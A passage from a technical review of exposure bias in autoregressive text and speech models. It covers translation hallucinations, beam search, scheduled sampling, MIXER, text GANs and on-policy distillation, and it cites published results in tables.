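The extra training made no real difference on familiar text but raised the scores on unfamiliar text by 4 to 7 percent.

Two German speakers also counted hallucinations, meaning translations that were at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. On the unfamiliar subjects, the German–English model hallucinated in 33 percent of its translations before minimum risk training and 26 percent afterward. On medical text, the figure was only 1 percent before that training.

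In one case, the source was a line from the Koran telling the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth. The model wrote "Do not drive or use machines", which sounds like a medicine leaflet. After minimum risk training, it wrote "Do not apply to dleugner", which is bad English but at least contains a garbled copy of the German word for "denier".

To see why the model hallucinated, Wang and Sennrich took the correct translation of an unfamiliar sentence and a random medical sentence of the same length, and compared the probabilities the model gave to each successive word. The correct translation got clearly higher probabilities only for the first few words, and after that the two were similar. Once the model has started a wrong sentence, the German source therefore does little to correct it. Minimum risk training widened the gap in probability between the two sentences.

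The pattern was similar on medical text, except that the first few words of the correct translation had a much larger advantage, so the model was much less likely to start a wrong sentence. These results qualify He and colleagues' explanation, because a source sentence can keep a translation on course only if the model continues to use it.

### Why a wider search can make translations worse

The same finding helps explain why, in translation, searching harder for the most probable sentence can give a worse one. Suppose a model gives each of the first two words of a correct translation a probability of 0.3, and each of the next ten 0.4. It gives each of the first two words of a hallucination 0.05, and each of the next ten 0.6. After two words, the hallucination is 36 times less probable than the correct translation, so a narrow beam search drops it. A wider beam may keep it, and by the twelfth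 word it is 1.6 times as probable as the correct translation.

Wang and Sennrich found this pattern when they varied the number of candidates that beam search kept. The results are for the unfamiliar subjects.

| Candidates kept | BLEU, teacher forcing | Hallucinations | BLEU, minimum risk training | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 | 27% | 11.3 | 24% |
| 4 | 11.2 | 33% | 12.0 | 26% |
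| 50 | 9.4 | 39% | 10.9 | 32% |

Hallucinations became more common with both training methods as the beam widened. With a single candidate, the difference between the methods could easily be due to chance, since the annotators rated only 200 translations from each system. The benefit is clearer with four candidates, where they rated 500.

Wang and Sennrich concluded that exposure bias is "partially to blame" for hallucinations, and their evidence supports no stronger claim. Minimum risk training trains the model on its own output, but it also rewards good whole sentences, and either could explain the drop in hallucinations. Most of the problem remained after this training, with about a quarter of the translations still hallucinations.

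### What an average over familiar text misses

If 1 percent of medical translations are hallucinations that score zero, eliminating all of them would raise the average score from 58.9 to only about 59.5. Eliminating a fifth of them, roughly what minimum risk training achieved on unfamiliar text, would add about 0.1. The scores varied by about 0.4 between training runs, so a test on familiar text would almost certainly not detect the improvement.

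Asking people for the next word could miss the failure too, even on unfamiliar text. After "Do not drive or", a person continuing the English would probably choose "use", as the model did. EB-C would count that choice as correct, although the whole sentence is wrong.

The Wikipedia results are similarly limited because He et al. took their prompts from the same kind of articles that the model was trained on. We can therefore infer little from the effect of 1 or 2 percent about how the model would perform on unfamiliar material.

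Rare failures can also leave the average score almost unchanged when the text is familiar. In *Doc2FRC*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used models with 7 billion parameters to translate long documents in chunks of 256 to 512 tokens. For each chunk, the model received the source text of the previous chunk, either alone or with its own translation. On TED talks translated from English, adding the translation lowered BLEU only from 39.51 to 39.35. The loss was clearer for talks translated into English. On web novels, adding the translation made names and terms more consistent.

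The model fell into repetition on 22 of about 2,200 chunks from the TED talks when its input included its own earlier translation. Another chunk followed 19 of these, and the model failed to recover in 17 of those cases. When its input was only the source text, a bad translation of one chunk could not affect the next.

The 17 failures probably come from far fewer separate collapses. One Chinese translation stayed broken for nine chunks in a row, and Wang, Lin and colleagues counted only nine broken chunks in Chinese overall. Even so, the result shows that a modern translation model can't reliably recover on its own once it has started to loop, although looping affects only about 1 percent of chunks.

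### When the prefix gives away the answer

He et al. warned that a prefix from a single reference answer can reveal the rest, as "I watched" reveals "a movie" in their dialogue example. This can make even a perfect model seem to do worse when continuing its own text.

Suppose people are asked what they did yesterday, and half say "I watched a movie" while the other half say "I went to school". A model has learned to give these two answers with exactly the same frequencies. The reference answer is "I watched a movie", and we score only the last two words of the model's reply.

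| First two words | Last two words | Match with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| "I watched", from the reference | "a movie" | 2 of 2 |
| "I watched", from the model (half the time) | "a movie" | 2 of 2 |
| "I went", from the model (half the time) | "to school" | 0 of 2 |

The model scores 100 percent after the reference prefix and 50 percent on average after its own prefix. It therefore appears to do twice as well with the reference prefix, although it has no exposure bias. With ten equally common answers that shared no words, it would appear to do ten times as well.

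Translation has the same problem. In one example, the reference translation of a German sentence meaning "we can't simply do that" was "It is impossible for us to do that". Giving the model the opening words "It is" reveals which of several good phrasings the translator chose. EB-C avoids this, but it requires an oracle or human judges.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) avoids the problem by removing the model's earlier words instead of replacing them with a reference. It tested three open reasoning models and one leading model on real conversations. Replacing all of a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often left the quality of its next reply about the same, as did keeping only the latest exchange.

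One reason is that 36 percent of the users' messages made sense without the earlier conversation. The models also sometimes carried their own reasoning errors and invented facts into later turns, so the benefits and harms of seeing earlier replies may partly cancel out. This does not measure exposure bias, because shortening the history is different from replacing it with better writing. No one appears to have published a comparable measurement for summarization in 2025 or 2026.

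### Cleaning up speech

The largest recent gaps come from audio. Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025), in *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, trained models to remove noise from recordings. Software converts the sound into tokens, and the model predicts the clean tokens one time step at a time, using the noisy recording and the clean tokens so far. To test intelligibility, they ran speech recognition on the output and the clean original and measured how much the transcripts differed.

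The table gives this word error rate for four systems. The third results column shows models trained without teacher forcing for the last five passes through the data. The last column shows models of about the same size that never receive any output tokens.

| System | Clean prefix | Own prefix | Own prefix, after further training | No prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 18.3% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 30.2% |
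| EnCodec with Vocos | 15.8% | 32.8% | 21.7% | 22.0% |
| DAC | 27.3% | 56.0% | 31.7% | 31.2% |
| WavLM | 20.8% | 27.7% | 22.8% | 22.4% |

The error rate of the EnCodec and DAC systems roughly doubled when the model had to continue from its own tokens. Della Libera and colleagues noted that evidence from text suggests little harm, and explained that the EnCodec and DAC systems predict several tokens in parallel at each time step. If each of four tokens has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, at least one is wrong 34 percent of the time. The WavLM system predicts one token per step, and its error rate rose much less.

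However, the gap between the first two columns is inflated because the clean prefix comes from the reference recording. Neighboring moments of speech sound alike, so the clean tokens contain a good deal of information about what comes next.

The last column is a fairer comparison, because neither its models nor those using their own prefixes receive clean tokens. In all four systems, the model did worse with its own earlier output than a similar model did with no earlier output. For DAC, the error rate was 56.0 percent with earlier output and 31.2 percent without it. This is strong evidence that the models' own mistakes did real harm. The further training also lowered the error rate by 5 to 24 percentage points, although the models still generated text from their own earlier tokens.

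In the EnCodec system, an automatic rating of sound quality fell only from 3.17 with clean prefixes to 3.15 with the model's own prefixes. The speech sounded about as clean but contained many more wrong words.

### Generating speech from text

Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap between training and inference in LM-based TTS models*, gave another reason why audio might be more vulnerable. Speech systems typically use 50 to 100 tokens per second, so one syllable can take several tokens and a long sentence can take over a thousand. The researchers reported that speech generated this way tends to speed up, stop early or repeat itself.

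One speech study compared a model's predicted tokens with those in a real recording. The model matched far fewer when it continued from its own tokens than when it continued from the recording's. This is a poor measure of harm, because the recording's earlier tokens give away part of the answer. Similar sounds can also have different tokens, and if the generated speech runs slightly ahead of the recording, even a correct word can count as a series of errors.

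Word error rates are more informative. Zhang and colleagues further trained two existing models, CosyVoice and CosyVoice2, either with teacher forcing alone or with some of each model's own tokens mixed in.

| Model and test set | Teacher forcing | With the model's own tokens | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, LibriSpeech | 8.17% | 5.38% | 34% |
| CosyVoice2, LibriSpeech | 6.23% | 4.21% | 32% |
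| CosyVoice, Seed-TTS | 6.54% | 6.34% | 3% |
| CosyVoice2, Seed-TTS | 4.83% | 4.64% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues suggested that errors have less time to build up in the Seed-TTS recordings, which all last less than ten seconds. That fits the original claim about exposure bias, but the models also trained on LibriSpeech, so they may have improved more on LibriSpeech because the material was familiar. Comparing short and long recordings from the same collection would separate the two explanations.

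Some newer audio systems also predict continuous values instead of choosing from a fixed set of tokens, so small errors can enter the context at every step. *Masked Autoregressive Speech Enhancement with Continuous Neural Audio Codec Representations* (2026) describes a system that rounds each prediction to values from a fixed set before feeding it back. Text models don't need this step, because they already choose tokens from a fixed set.

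### An input the model can override

A model's earlier output may cause errors even when the input contains the answer. In *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that label a speaker's emotion as a recording plays. These systems often feed the previous label back to the model. When they inserted each of six possible labels in turn before the same audio, accuracy fell from 72.5 to 30.4 percent.

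This was a harsh test, because five of the six labels were wrong for any given clip, while the model alone was wrong only about a quarter of the time. But in normal use, feeding back the model's own predictions still lowered accuracy by up to 49 percentage points. Liu and colleagues distinguished the problem from ordinary exposure bias, because the old label changed how the model interpreted new audio.

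The previous label mattered most when the audio was ambiguous. On those clips, a correct previous label raised accuracy by 17 to 41 points, and the models adopted a wrong one 26 to 87 percent of the time. Wang and Sennrich's translation model produced translations unfaithful to the source mostly on subjects it had not learned to translate. In both cases, the input did the least to prevent errors when the model was least able to interpret it.

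## What training on a model's own output shows

Researchers have often argued for exposure bias indirectly. They reasoned that if a model writes better after training on its own output, then training only on real text must have harmed it. For example, minimum risk training reduced hallucinations in translation, and similar methods have raised scores on other tasks. But the argument works only if the new method changes nothing except the prefixes the model trains on, and few methods meet that condition.

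### Scheduled sampling

In scheduled sampling, Bengio and colleagues replaced some of the real words in training prefixes with the model's own. For the sentence "the ship left port", training works as follows:

1. The model predicts the first word, and the loss depends on the probability it gave to the real one, "the".
2. The training program flips a weighted coin. With probability ε it adds the real word to the prefix, and otherwise it adds a word from the model's own prediction.
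3. The model predicts the next word from that prefix, but the target still comes from the real sentence. If "sank" has replaced "left", the prefix is "the ship sank" and the target is "port".
4. As training continues, the program lowers ε from 1, which is teacher forcing, toward 0.

The gradual schedule gives the model time to learn before it has to rely on its own words. The table shows image captioning results. All three scores measure overlap with human-written captions, and higher is better.

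| Words mixed into the prefix | BLEU | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (teacher forcing) | 28.8 | 24.2 | 89.5 |
| The model's own, on a schedule | 30.6 | 24.3 | 92.1 |
| Random words, on a schedule | 29.2 | 24.2 | 90.9 |
| Only the model's own, from the start | 11.2 | 15.7 | 49.7 |

Scheduled sampling raised BLEU by 6 percent, and Bengio and colleagues won a 2015 captioning contest with it. To check whether the method was just a form of regularization, they also trained a model on random words in place of its own predictions. Random words produced about a fifth of the gain on BLEU but more than half of the gain on CIDEr. Part of the benefit therefore came from having noise in the prefix, even noise that didn't resemble the model's own mistakes.

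They also trained a model to write out the grammatical structure of sentences, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 86.5 to 88.1. The model was prone to overfitting because it had only 40,000 training sentences, and they wrote that they couldn't tell whether the method had reduced overfitting or the mismatch between training and generation.

The largest gain came in speech recognition, where a model labeled each short slice of a recording. With teacher forcing, it mislabeled 15.0 percent of slices when it received the true earlier labels and 46.0 percent when it used its own. With the best version of scheduled sampling, the two error rates were 34.3 and 34.5 percent. (The first rate in each pair comes from validation recordings and the second from test recordings.)

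The new method almost closed the gap, making the model much better at its actual task but far worse at using correct labels. The same label often lasts for several slices, so a model given the true labels can mostly copy the last one. A model trained only on its own labels did nearly as well at the task, and Bengio and colleagues concluded that it effectively ignored those labels and relied on the sound. That works when a recording contains the answer, but a model writing a story has to use what it has already written.

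### Huszár's objection

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that scheduled sampling trains a model toward the wrong distribution, even with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to learn the right one. This happens because the method can pair a prefix generated by the model with a target from a real sentence that began differently.

A model that has perfectly learned a language in which "AA" and "BB" are equally common will write B as the first letter half the time. If the training text is "AA" and the program replaces its first letter with a B from the model, the target for the second letter is still A. The model therefore learns to write "BA", which never occurs in the language.

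When the first letter comes from the model and the target from the data, the two are independent. The target is A half the time after either letter, so the best prediction ignores the first letter and gives A and B 50 percent each. If the program keeps the real letter with probability ε, the best chance of repeating the first letter is:

P(repeat) = ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × ½ = (1 + ε)/2

| Chance of keeping the real letter (ε) | Best chance of repeating it | Impossible texts (AB or BA) |
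|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

At ε = 0, the model's second-letter error, measured by total variation distance, is 0.5 after either first letter, so its EB-C is exactly 1. By that measure the model has no exposure bias, even though half of the texts it generates are impossible and teacher forcing would have produced a perfect model.

Ranzato and colleagues gave an example of the same defect. If the real sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", scheduled sampling teaches it to write "walk" again.

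Huszár guessed that the method won a contest despite having the wrong target because training had stopped before the model reached that target, and early stopping and the schedule for ε had happened to combine well. The defect also matters less when the word the model predicts usually matches the real one. That is probably why the method did no visible harm in the grammar task, where most sentences have only one correct answer.

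Huszár blamed bad samples on the training loss instead of the prefixes. Maximum likelihood minimizes KL(P‖Q), or forward KL, which heavily penalizes a model for missing something that occurs in real text. Reverse KL, KL(Q‖P), heavily penalizes a model for writing something that seldom occurs. Suppose real text consists of two sensible sentences, each 49.5 percent of the time, and nonsense 1 percent of the time. Two limited models are available:

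| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Nonsense | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad model | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Narrow model | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favors the broad model, even though that model writes nonsense 30 percent of the time. Reverse KL favors the narrow model, which nearly always writes the same sentence. Exposure bias can't explain the nonsense, because each model chooses a whole sentence at once, without a prefix. A method that reduces nonsense may therefore work because it changes the direction of the divergence.

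### Rewarding the whole text

Ranzato and colleagues' method, MIXER, starts from a model trained by teacher forcing. At first the model generates only the last two or three words of each training text, and this portion gradually grows to cover the whole text. Each finished text is scored with BLEU or ROUGE, and the score serves as a reward. Training then makes the words the model generated more probable if the reward was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower.

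"Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks" compared MIXER with two methods that also feed the model its own predictions but still compute the loss word by word. One was scheduled sampling, and the other was end-to-end training, which feeds each step a weighted blend of the model's most probable words. The table gives ROUGE for the headline task and BLEU for the other tasks.

| Training method | Headlines | Translation | Image captions |
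|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 13.01 | 17.74 | 27.80 |
| Scheduled sampling | 12.18 | 20.12 | 28.16 |
| End-to-end | 12.78 | 17.77 | 26.42 |
| MIXER | 16.22 | 20.73 | 29.16 |

If the main problem had been that the models weren't trained on their own output, all three alternatives should have helped. Scheduled sampling achieved most of MIXER's gain in translation. But on headlines, the two word-by-word methods, scheduled sampling and end-to-end training, both scored below teacher forcing, and end-to-end training never beat teacher forcing by more than 0.03 points on any task.

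The choice of reward also made a large difference. On headlines, teacher forcing had a BLEU score of 8.16. MIXER raised this to 9.32 with BLEU as the reward, but lowered it to 5.80 with ROUGE. Both versions trained on prefixes from the model's own output, so the prefixes can't explain why one scored above teacher forcing and the other below it.

### Models trained against a critic

Text GANs learn from their own samples, so in theory they avoid exposure bias. Early studies reported that these models wrote better text than maximum-likelihood models. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia and colleagues showed that these reports had overlooked diversity. In one test, they scored each model's text by the average negative log probability that a fixed network, the oracle, gave it, so lower scores mean more probable text.

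| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

At a temperature of 1, the maximum-likelihood model has the worst score. Lowering the temperature gives it a better score than every GAN without any new training. The best score in the table comes from a temperature near zero, where the model is useless because it writes the same sequence every time.

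Caccia and colleagues measured quality and diversity together over a range of temperatures. On news text, maximum likelihood gave better quality than the GANs at every level of diversity, even though they had tried six times as many training settings for their own GAN. They also saw diversity drop sharply as soon as adversarial training began, so the GANs' apparent gains may have resembled the effect of a lower temperature. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) also ranked maximum likelihood first when it scored quality and diversity together.

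Most of these GANs began with maximum-likelihood training, and the best ones changed little after it, so they were a weak test of training without teacher forcing. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) provided a better test. Its model, ScratchGAN, learned only from a second network that scored each word as ScratchGAN generated it.

He and colleagues measured EB-C for both kinds of GAN in their artificial language. ScratchGAN's values were mostly below 1, so it usually predicted the next word better after its own text than after the oracle's. RankGAN's values were lower than those for maximum likelihood but still slightly above 1, which He and colleagues attributed to RankGAN's early training on real prefixes. This is good evidence that the training method affects exposure bias and that EB-C can detect the change.

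However, ScratchGAN did not write clearly better text than a model trained by maximum likelihood. According to He and colleagues, its creators acknowledged that it was inferior, but the creators themselves called the two comparable overall, with ScratchGAN slightly better on a measure of whole-sentence meaning and worse on local consistency. Its perplexity on news was 154, compared with 42 for maximum likelihood, but perplexity uses real prefixes and so favors a model that trained on them.

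A model can thus have less exposure bias without writing better, because EB-C compares two of its errors and both can be large. This doesn't prove that exposure bias was harmless, because adversarial training is hard to stabilize and may have removed one source of harm while adding a bigger one. Caccia and colleagues concluded only that exposure bias is "less of an issue" than the difficulties of training GANs.

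### A teacher that scores the student's text

Since 2023, much of the work on this problem has moved to on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes an answer and a larger teacher scores every token of it. Off-policy distillation uses text from the teacher or a fixed dataset instead. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) gives the usual on-policy loss, where S is the student and T is the teacher:

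L = average over the student's texts of Σₜ KL(S(· | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) ‖ T(· | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁))

This avoids Huszár's objection. If a student model learning the two-letter language writes B, its target is the teacher's prediction after B, which is another B. The teacher also serves as the expert in imitation learning who can judge the situations a learner gets into. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) uses the method to restore reasoning ability in models compressed to very low numerical precision.

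The loss above is reverse KL, while standard distillation uses forward KL. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that reverse KL heavily penalizes the student for producing text to which the teacher assigns low probability, but barely penalizes it for leaving out text the teacher might have written. A researcher who switches from standard distillation to this method therefore changes both the prefixes and the direction of the divergence.

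Dhakal and colleagues compared several methods on a GPT-2 student with 120 million parameters. The table gives the student's average ROUGE-L score on five sets of instructions.

| Method | Text used in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Fixed | 17.20 |
| Reverse KL | Fixed | 17.56 |
| GKD | Student's own | 17.51 |
| MiniLLM | Largely student's own | 21.32 |
| DistillLens | Fixed | 21.12 |

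GKD gained 0.31 points over the standard method, slightly less than reverse KL gained on fixed text. MiniLLM gained more than four points, but DistillLens gained very nearly four without using the student's text. Most of MiniLLM's lead over GKD must come from other differences, since both methods train on text the student generates.

Training on the student's own text can also make the student worse. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with models that answer questions about images, students trained with forward KL on fixed text averaged 65.0 on six benchmarks, while those trained with GKD averaged 62.7. Training with GKD also took 2.7 times as long as ordinary distillation. Chen and colleagues suggested that a small student often writes wrong answers to hard visual questions, and that training on these may be counterproductive.

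*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that off-policy methods, once tuned, combined the skills of several specialist teachers about as well as on-policy distillation. It also cites work in which training on fixed text was enough when teacher and student started from the same base model. That makes sense because such a student already writes much like its teacher, so its prefixes should soon resemble the teacher's. The paper also notes that in studies of agents, training on fixed text was adequate for single tasks, but performance declined when researchers combined tasks.

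### Changing only the prefixes

To isolate exposure bias, researchers need to change where the prefixes come from while keeping the divergence the same. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) makes this comparison for student models that train only on the openings of their own answers.

| Text used in training | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own | Largest and most stable gain | Clear but smaller gain |
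| From another source | Slight gain | Often worse than no training |

Training on the student's own text worked better under both divergences. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of two complete methods, because the direction of the divergence can't explain the gain. But the students were never trained on the later parts of their answers, where the most damage should accumulate if the original claim is right. The gain therefore supports the view that training on a model's own prefixes helps, but it is little evidence on whether errors build up with length.

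*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) tests combinations of the same two factors and reaches a similar result. With the same number of training steps, students trained on their own prefixes became more accurate, especially when the training texts were long. The direction of the divergence had more effect on how varied and long their answers were.

The advantage can disappear when methods are compared at equal computation instead of equal training steps, because a student must generate new text throughout training, while a teacher's text can be stored and reused. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher and texts of 128 tokens, students trained on stored text reached 38 to 40 percent on a mathematics test. Students trained on their own text needed substantially more computation to reach the same scores. Comparing at equal computation is useful for choosing a method, but comparing at equal steps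 is more relevant to exposure bias.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the source of a single token matters. Their method adds one sampled token to a real prefix, and it worked better when the token came from the student than when it came from the teacher. Both versions add the same amount of extra training, so this comparison supports using the student's own output more directly than the method's overall gain does.

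The choice of divergence alone can have a large effect. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) always trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on its own answers, with a teacher that had extra information about each problem. The table shows the model's accuracy on problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics contest.

| Divergence | Before training | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 36.7% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
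| Reverse KL | 36.7% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

With prefixes from the same source, the choice of divergence made a difference of 6.4 points after 50 steps. Forward KL did better here, but reverse KL did better in the experiment on answer openings, so neither is best in general. If a comparison changes both the divergence and the source of the prefixes, researchers could easily attribute to the prefixes a gain that came from the divergence, or miss a gain from the prefixes that the divergence canceled.

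Even when an experiment holds the divergence constant, the teacher's texts and the student's may differ in how often they are replaced. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) uses a typical design, in which the teacher generates its texts once, before training, and the student generates new ones at every step. Training on new text gives the student less opportunity to overfit, whichever model generated it. Having the teacher generate new texts at every step too would remove this difference but require more compute.

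### Reinforcement learning on sampled answers

Reasoning models are usually also trained on their own output. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. Because all the prefixes come from the model, the mismatch that teacher forcing creates between training and generation disappears. MIXER was an early version of this kind of training.

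Reinforcement learning also changes the goal from writing likely text to writing text that earns a reward. In the earlier worksheet example, careful students got 99 percent of answers right and an equal number of careless ones got 50 percent. A model that imitates those worksheets perfectly has no exposure bias, but it gets only 74.5 percent of answers right. Reinforcement learning could raise its accuracy to 99 percent by teaching it to write only like the careful students. None of that improvement would come from removing exposure bias.

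The same ambiguity affects Sinha and colleagues' suggestion that reinforcement learning helped Qwen3 models resist their own earlier errors. The models may have learned to recover by practicing on their own mistakes, or they may simply have learned to prefer correct answers. A fairer test would apply the same reward to two sets of answers, one written by the model and one by a different model, with the same mix of right and wrong answers in each.

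*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* reports a narrower result for student models trained with distillation and then reinforcement learning. Students distilled on their own prefixes were often at least as accurate as the others, but the direction of the KL divergence used in distillation affected how well reinforcement learning worked more than the choice of prefixes did.

### Why the gain can exceed the bias

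Even if only the prefixes change, the size of the improvement doesn't measure how severe exposure bias was. A small student can't match its teacher everywhere, and on-policy training directs its limited capacity to the kind of text it will write. The invented numbers below show what can happen.

| | Error on the teacher's text | Error on its own text | EB-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After off-policy training | 0.20 | 0.21 | 1.05 |
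| After on-policy training | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.68 |

Before training on its own output, the student's error was only 5 percent higher on its own text than on the teacher's. Training reduces that error by 29 percent, but most of the improvement comes from specializing in its own text, and its predictions on the teacher's text get worse. The size of the improvement is therefore a large overestimate of the original harm.

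A failure to improve is equally hard to interpret. The student may have had exposure bias but failed to improve because the teacher gave poor guidance on flawed text, as Wang and colleagues suspect, or because the student's wrong answers were bad training material. Researchers could distinguish these cases by reporting the error on both kinds of text, before and after training, alongside the final score.
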